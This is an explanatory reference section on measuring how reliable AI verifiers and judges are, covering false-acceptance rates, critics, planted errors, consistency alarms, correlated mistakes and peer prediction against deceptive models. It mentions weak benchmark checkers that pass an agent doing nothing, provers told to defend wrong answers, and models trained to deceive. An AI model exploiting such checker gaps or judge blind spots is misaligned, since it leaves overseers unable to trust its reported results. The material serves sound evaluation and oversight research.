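These numbers refer to wrong answers, not questions. Sonnet got 47 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions wrong, so collecting 59 wrong answers from it would take about 250 similar questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only eight wrong, so collecting 59 from it would take about 1,460. Sampling ten answers to each of six questions isn't a substitute for using more questions, because a verifier that misses an error once will probably miss it again.

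Results by subject need even more data. If a test includes only five wrong answers in biology and the verifier accepts none of them, its false-acceptance rate in biology could still be as high as 45%.

The number of answers needed to compare the two acceptance rates depends on how far apart they are. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 67% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, and fewer than 20 answers of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. On HLE, it accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones. An 80% chance of detecting that difference if it is real (80% power) requires roughly 650 right and 650 wrong answers. Because Sonnet gets far more HLE questions wrong than right, the smallest adequate test would need about 2,200 questions. The experiment had 513, so it couldn't establish whether Haiku favoured wrong answers.

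### Numbers that look like competence

The share of verdicts that match the answer key is a poor measure of a verifier's competence. Haiku's verdicts on HLE matched the key 60% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini's on GPQA Diamond matched it 64% of the time. But Haiku's verdicts carried no useful signal, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54% of right answers and only 4% of wrong ones. A verifier that rejected all of Sonnet's HLE answers would have matched the key 81% of the time.

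Precision depends on the prover as well as the verifier, so a test should report how often the verifier accepts correct answers and how often it accepts incorrect ones. A user can then recalculate precision for a different prover accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two rates in estimating how well a model performs. It lets the rates differ between groups of outputs, since a judge may be much better on some groups than on others.

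Recalculating precision works only if the rates stay the same. Recalculating from Haiku's GPQA Diamond rates would have given 51% precision on HLE, but the actual precision was 15%.

### Testing a judge that listens to a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes an audit for anyone considering adding a critic. The audit tests whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

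The tester can answer the question about the critic without running a debate. The tester has the judge classify a set of answers alone, has the critic agree or disagree with each, and compares both sets of verdicts with the answer key. To find out whether the judge checks the critic's claims, the tester reads transcripts or has a model label them, as in the original experiments.

The audit sorts all five of the original pairings correctly, but the researchers derived it from those pairings, so this doesn't confirm that it works on others. They call it a well-supported hypothesis and acknowledge that they can't fully separate the critic's advantage from differences in general ability. It is also unknown whether the audit works for tasks without automatic checks, such as designing experiments.

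A judge that passes the audit is likely to benefit from a critic, but its verdicts may still be too unreliable to use. Opus 4.5 met both conditions and still accepted 47% of wrong answers after a debate. Since the audit already requires labelled answers, the tester may as well count the judge's acceptances with and without the critic. Reading transcripts is still useful because it can reveal a judge that would follow a bad critic. A more direct test would be to give the judge critiques the tester knows are wrong and count how often it accepts them.

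### Is solving the questions a fair test of judging them?

Having the verifier answer the questions itself is a test that takes much less work. *No Free Labels* provides the best evidence for this test. Krumdick and colleagues had six language models answer 200 questions, most of them written by finance professionals. One is about how a two-year telephone lease with uneven payments affects the accounts after nine months. The payments total \$21,000 over the two years, so the correct expense for nine months is \$7,875, although the customer has paid only \$3,000 by then. Experts marked all 1,200 answers, and five of the models then graded them as correct or incorrect.

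The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. "Solved" and "failed" refer to whether the judge itself had answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Failed, no reference | Solved, expert reference | Failed, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
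| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did worse on the questions it had failed than on the others, although the difference for Yi was small. Agreement on the failed questions was close to chance, but an expert's reference answer raised it to between 0.56 and 0.81. The judges could evidently compare an answer with a correct one but couldn't find the error without that reference. A tester should therefore withhold the answer key from the verifier, because otherwise the test would measure only its ability to compare answers.

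Having the verifier solve the question first does not fix the problem. In a version of the test where the judge chose the correct answer from a pair, GPT-4o's agreement on questions it had failed fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when it received its own answer as the reference. On average, the judges were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they had written themselves. A verifier tested on other models' answers may therefore do worse when it checks its own.

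The debate and proof-checking experiments suggest that a model's ability to solve problems is a poor guide to its ability to judge answers. Gemini 3 Flash could solve few of its puzzles but judged answers to them well with a critic's help. Claude Opus 4.8 was no better at rejecting invalid proofs than gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker prover.

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. A judge can test a proposed puzzle rule even if it could not have found the rule itself, but to check the lease calculation it has to know the accounting rule, and then it can do the calculation. The judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study also had no critic, could not question the prover, and were all models that are now old.

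A verifier's own score is therefore a useful warning on tasks where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as finding it, but it can't replace counting how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers. The score is more useful for splitting the results by whether the verifier can solve the question alone. On questions it can solve, comparing its own answer with the prover's may work as well as a long dialogue. The protocol is most valuable on the questions the verifier fails, so the tester should check whether the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones on those questions too.

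### Planting errors

When a prover rarely makes mistakes, a tester can plant errors instead of waiting for 59 to occur. The tester can also see which kinds of error the verifier misses. For example, GPT-5.5 reliably caught arithmetic errors but overlooked hidden premises.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies a particularly careful version of this to programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. In the Veritas system, a coding agent writes these programs. To score them, the researchers needed verdicts they could trust, so they first tested the official checkers that come with several benchmarks.

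They started from a correct solution, such as the sequence of database changes needed to rebook a flight, and built variants of it. A "near-miss" leaves out one step or changes one value slightly, and the checker must reject it. An "equivalent" adds something harmless, such as an extra look-up, and the checker must accept it. Doing nothing must fail. The test then had to pass up to five gates:

1. The checker accepts the correct solution.
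2. It accepts some variants and rejects others, which rules out a checker that always gives the same verdict.
3. If someone deletes one check from the checker, at least one variant exposes the deletion.
4. A person examines every verdict that contradicts the intended label, and decides whether the variant or the checker is at fault.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

Many official checkers were weak. On 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, the checker judged every variant correctly. On another 33, it accepted at least one near-miss and caught only 53% of the near-misses on average. On 23 of the remaining 24, an agent would have got full marks for doing nothing. Anyone who uses a weak checker as the answer key for testing a verifier will mislabel some wrong answers as right.

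The gates apply to code, but most of them also work for a language model that judges arguments. For the deletion gate, this means planting varied errors. If the verifier is supposed to check units, premises and citations, the test needs at least one argument that fails only on its units, one only on a premise, and one only on a citation.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran all five gates on τ²-bench and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, but only the first, second and fourth on two command-line benchmarks. They stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy verdict, because the gates cover only the variants they built and not everything an agent might do. Real attempts may be harder to judge. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes but only 6% of the wrong options Sonnet was told to defend. A low false-acceptance rate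 on planted errors therefore doesn't establish that a verifier is good, though a high rate can show that it is bad.

### Automated stress tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that the research organisation RAND has released to generate some of these tests automatically. The software uses a language model to rewrite a response so that the correct verdict is reversed. It also makes versions that should receive the same verdict as the original, by changing the spacing, paraphrasing the text, or changing its length. It can submit identical responses repeatedly too.

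None of the four judges tested on each benchmark was reliable throughout. On two of the three benchmarks that included layout tests, judges did worst when only the layout had changed. Results on one task also did little to predict results on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores varied most between tests when it graded student essays and least when it classified harmful content, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's showed the opposite pattern.

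The samples are too small to rank the judges. In one test, the judges read records of AI agents' actions that software had edited to show the agents breaking a rule. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 14 of 16 records correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11, but the 95% intervals overlap, at 62% to 98% and 41% to 89%. The test also took a lot of human work, because reviewers first had to correct 14 of the 16 edited records.

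Consistency tests also don't measure whether a verdict is right. A judge that accepted every answer would pass all the layout, paraphrase, length and repetition tests. It would fail only on the rewritten responses that deserve the opposite verdict.

### When to ask for a stronger check

A tested verifier still makes mistakes, so its user has to decide which verdicts to act on and which answers to send to a stronger check, such as an expert. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. Accepting a wrong answer costs $a$, rejecting a right one costs $r$, and a stronger check that never errs costs $s$. Accepting then costs $(1-p)a$ on average and rejecting costs $pr$. When the two cutoffs below leave room between them, the cheapest policy is to

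- accept if $p > 1 - s/a$,
- reject if $p < s/r$,
- and otherwise use the stronger check.

With $s = 1$, $a = 10$ and $r = 4$, the user should accept an answer if its probability of being correct is above 90% and reject it if that probability is below 25%. On GPQA Diamond, 93.5% of the answers that Haiku accepted were right, compared with just over half of the others. The user would therefore accept the 108 answers that Haiku accepted, send the other 90 to the expert, and reject none. If the penalty for a wrong acceptance, $a$, were 20 instead of 10, the cutoff for accepting would be 95%, which is above Haiku's 93.5%, so the user would send all 198 answers to the expert.

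*When to Trust the Cheap Check*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proves that the best policies have this two-threshold form. It also gives an algorithm that decides case by case whether to accept, reject or defer. The algorithm keeps wrong acceptances and wrong rejections below limits the user chooses, with no assumptions about the questions, the model or the weak verifier. On Sudoku puzzles, it was as reliable as using the stronger check on every answer, but used that check about half as often.

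The guarantee can be this strong because the algorithm can always use the stronger check. If the weak verifier's scores carry no information, as with Haiku on HLE, tight limits on both errors force the algorithm to send most answers to that check. This protects the user from the bad verifier but saves almost nothing. For questions that no expert can settle, there is no stronger check.

*Trust or Escalate* (2025) accepts a judge's choice between two responses only when the judge's confidence is high enough, and guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. People can agree on a wrong answer, so the method suits questions of preference better than physics problems that most people would get wrong.

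If someone tries 20 confidence cutoffs on labelled data and keeps the one with the fewest errors, some of its apparent success will be luck. A safe method is to start with the strictest cutoff, test whether its error rate is below the limit with 95% confidence, and move to a looser cutoff only if it passes, repeating the test each time.

Zhang and colleagues point out that guarantees based on labelled data depend on how well the data represent the cases in which people use the system. Their bound on false passes needs no labelled data, so it avoids this problem.

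| Method | What it limits | What must hold in use |
|---|---|---|
| No false acceptance among 59 wrong answers | The average false-acceptance rate | The verifier, the prover and the mix of questions are the same as in the test |
| Confidence cutoff set on labelled data | The average error rate among trusted verdicts | New cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones |
| Two thresholds, adjusted during use | Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections | A trustworthy stronger check stays available |
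| Random checks with known error bounds | The chance of accepting any particular false claim | The bounds hold for every prover and every conversation |

Replacing the prover with a newer model breaks the match for the first two methods, even if the questions stay the same, because the new model may make errors that are harder to spot. Questions with answer keys are also ones that somebody has already answered, so a verifier tested on them may face harder questions in use, and nobody can count its mistakes on those.

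## Can an incompetent verifier be detected without correct answers?

Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a verifier's behavior may be enough to reveal its incompetence when a question has no answer key. After Haiku's acceptance gap collapsed on HLE, they called the collapse "a ground-truth-free signal" that the verifier had reached the limit of its competence. Four months later, the same three researchers contradicted this, stating in Zhang et al. that computing the gap requires correctness labels.

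The gap is the accuracy on accepted answers minus the accuracy on the rest, so nobody can calculate it without knowing which answers are correct. Without the answer key, the HLE records show only that Haiku accepted 158 of Sonnet's answers and did not accept 355. Sonnet's final answers were right on 103 questions. The gap would have been +65 points if Haiku had accepted all 103 correct answers and −29 if it had accepted none of them, but the verdicts would look the same in both cases. The researchers could see the collapse only because HLE has an answer key.

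### What one can learn from the verdicts alone

The acceptance rate is enough to identify a verifier that accepts everything or nothing. Intermediate rates are hard to interpret because they also depend on how often the prover is right. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 67% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. If those rates held on another set of questions, its overall acceptance rate would lie between them, so an overall rate of 80% would prove that something had changed. On HLE, Haiku accepted 31% of answers, which is well inside that range. Someone who assumed the GPQA rates still held would have calculated that Sonnet was right on about 31% of the questions and that 66% of the accepted answers were right, when the true figures were 19% and 15%.

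A verifier that never challenges the prover is not using the dialogue, but the number of challenges doesn't show whether they are good. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku averaged 1.7 rounds of challenges with Sonnet and Flash-Lite averaged 1.9 with Gemini, yet only Haiku's verdicts were clearly informative.

Answer changes are similarly ambiguous. If a prover changes its answer to a question with one right option, at least one of the two answers was wrong, but it could be the new one. Revision made Sonnet slightly less accurate on GPQA Diamond and GPT-5.5 more accurate on HLE, but one could not tell whether revision had helped or hurt without the answer keys.

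Running a verifier repeatedly on the same answer gives a minimum for its error rate. If it accepts the answer in seven runs and rejects it in three, at least three of the ten verdicts are wrong, whether or not the answer is correct. But a verifier that makes the same mistake every time, as Kong and colleagues' trained proof verifier often did, shows no disagreement between runs.

All four observations are more useful for monitoring a verifier that has already passed a test with labels. A large shift in any of them is a reason to repeat the test.

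### Testing for contradictions

Contradictory verdicts are better evidence of incompetence, because at least one of them must be wrong. A tester can provoke them with the test below, which is this reference's own reasoning, not a published method.

Take questions with $m$ options, exactly one of which is right. Have the prover defend every option, each in a separate dialogue, and let $k$ be the average number of options per question that the verifier accepts. At most one accepted option per question can be right, so the verifier accepts at least $k-1$ of the $m-1$ wrong options on average. Its false-acceptance rate $f$ therefore satisfies

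$$f \ge \frac{k-1}{m-1}.$$

If the verifier accepts two options out of five on average, its false-acceptance rate $f$ is between 25%, if it always accepts the correct option, and 50%, if it never does. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an option is correct by $t/f$, where $t$ is the true-acceptance rate. Since $t$ can't exceed 1, this factor is at most $(m-1)/(k-1)$ when the verifier accepts an average of $k$ options out of $m$ and $k$ is above 1.

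| Options accepted on average, out of 5 | Lowest possible false-acceptance rate | Highest possible false-acceptance rate | Most that acceptance can multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | no limit |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 8 |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 4 |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 2 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The test can show that a verifier is incompetent but not that it is competent, because a verifier that accepts exactly one option per question might pick the right one every time, a wrong one every time, or one at random.

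The test can also miss a verifier as bad as Haiku was on HLE. Haiku accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones there, so its acceptance slightly lowered the odds that an answer was right. A verifier with those rates would accept about 1.5 options out of five. From that, the test would show a false-acceptance rate of at least 13%, which is consistent with acceptance multiplying the odds by more than seven.

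Counting the accepted options on each question can give a stronger result than using only the average count. Suppose each question has five options, one of them right, and a verifier accepts none on half of the questions and two on the other half. The average is one, so the formula gives a lower bound of zero. But the verifier must have accepted a wrong option wherever it accepted two, so its false-acceptance rate is at least 12.5%. It also missed the right option wherever it accepted none, so its true-acceptance rate is at most 50%.

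The result applies to options that the prover was told to defend. Haiku's results on GPQA Diamond suggest that these may be easier to reject than the prover's honest mistakes. The test also needs well-written questions, since a good verifier would look incompetent on a question with two defensible options.

### Published tests based on consistency

Researchers have used the same logic on models whose decisions nobody can check directly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested models on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. It found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. Someone who doesn't know the right decision in either case can still see that the model made a mistake.

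*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies this idea to groups of judges. If two judges disagree about whether an answer is right, at least one of them is wrong. The user sets a requirement, such as that every judge must be right more than half the time on each type of case. A program then checks every possible mix of cases in the unknown answer key. If, given their verdicts, the judges could not all meet the requirement under any mix, at least one must fall short, and the alarm goes off. There are no false alarms, provided that the questions have right answers. But the alarm can't identify which judge is at fault, and judges that share a mistake won't set it off.

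The paper's example uses 25 pairs of chatbot responses. GPT-4 and a panel of people each judged which response in a pair was better or called a tie. They disagreed on nine pairs, so one of the two graders must have been wrong at least five times. Measured against the votes of other human experts, one grader was wrong 11 times and the other 10, so the disagreements revealed fewer than half of the mistakes.

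Corrada-Emmanuel claims the verdicts also prove that at least one grader was right no more than half the time on some type of case. The published counts don't support this. If the first response was better in 3 pairs, the second was better in 18, and 4 were ties, both graders could have been right more than half the time on every type. The alarm's logic is sound, but this example should not have triggered it.

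### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With three or more verifiers, one can sometimes go further and estimate how accurate each one is. Suppose that each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and that their mistakes are independent. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$, they agree with probability

$$a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

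Three verifiers give three such equations. If every pair agrees 68% of the time, then either all three verifiers are right 80% of the time or all three are right 20% of the time. If we assume they do better than chance, their accuracy is 80%.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that uses a more general version of this method. Weaver combines more than 30 weak verifiers, including reward models, which are trained to score responses, and language models prompted as judges. It converts their scores into yes/no votes and discards verifiers that vote "yes" too often or too rarely for the difficulty of the questions. It then estimates the accuracy of the remaining verifiers from how often they agree with each other, and gives the more accurate ones more weight when choosing among many responses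 to the same question.

In *Weaver*, a post about the system of the same name, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report that individual verifiers were right 43% to 62% of the time on GPQA Diamond. Their collective choice was right 91% of the time when 20 or more agreed, so agreement was a good guide to which choices to trust. When they split evenly, it was right 48% of the time, not much better than the 43% accuracy of the answering model's first responses overall. Weaver chose a correct answer for 72.1% of the questions, compared with 45.5% for a majority vote among the responses.

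Weaver still needs labels for about 1% of the test data, for example five to ten question-answer pairs, to estimate how often the responses are right and to set the cutoffs for the votes. Learning the verifiers' weights directly from 1% of the labels lowered accuracy by 20.1% on average compared with using all the labels, so the information from agreement among the verifiers was valuable.

### When verifiers share mistakes

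The calculation depends on verifiers making independent mistakes. Suppose three verifiers judge 100 answers. A shared misconception makes all three wrong on 30, and on the other 70 each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Each verifier is right 63% of the time overall, but every pair agrees on about 87% of the answers, which gives an estimated accuracy of 93% under the equation above.

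Trusting only unanimous verdicts would not help. The three verifiers would agree on about 81 answers and be right on 51 of them, which is again 63%. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not detect the problem, because three excellent verifiers with independent mistakes would agree just as often.

Language models share mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. The adjustment matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. They compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity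 only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

Choosing a verifier from a different developer therefore doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. The models tested were open models available by early 2025, and the trend may have changed since. Anyone who relies on agreement between newer models should measure how much their mistakes overlap, which requires labels.

A verifier can also share mistakes with the prover. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges accepted more answers from models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%). Goel and colleagues acknowledge that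 this correlation does not show that similarity causes the leniency.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction rewards honest answers when nobody can check them. Suppose two people inspect the same house separately. If one honestly reports damp in the cellar, that makes the other's report easier to predict. An invented report usually doesn't. Peer prediction can therefore score each report by how much it improves predictions of the other, without anyone checking the house.

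*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Training with peer-prediction rewards restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost through malicious training, even though the model that produced the rewards had only 0.135 billion parameters.

In a comparison with peer prediction, ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for weak supervisors, because predicting one answer from another may require much less knowledge than deciding whether either is right.

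Peer prediction replaces the weak verifier's judgment more than it tests that judgment. It also needs several models' answers to the same questions. If those models share a misconception, their wrong answers will also help predict one another, so using the method still requires knowing how independent their mistakes are.

### How many labels can a judge save?

A compromise is to label a few answers and let a judge assess many more. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a large set of answers. On a labelled sample of 100 answers, it accepts 72, but only 60 of the 100 are right. The judge's acceptance rate therefore seems to overstate accuracy by 12 points, and subtracting these from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58% for the large set.

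Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much this can help. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, however many unlabelled answers the judge assesses. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Answers and verdicts are either right or wrong.
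- The labelled questions are a random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average.
- The judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly.

More generally, the share of labels that a judge can save is at most $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku's verdicts had a correlation of about 0.44 with the correctness of Sonnet's first answers, so they could save at most about 20% of the labels needed to estimate Sonnet's accuracy. On HLE, the correlation was −0.06, and the saving would be at most 0.4%. Measuring the correlation also requires labels.

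In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, judges rarely saved more than half of the labels, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it assessed. With yes/no verdicts, the only exceptions were leading models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

The theorem covers only estimates of how often the prover is right, not estimates of the verifier's false-acceptance rate.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters. A judge might be that accurate on rule-finding puzzles, but is less likely to be on questions where it lacks the necessary facts.
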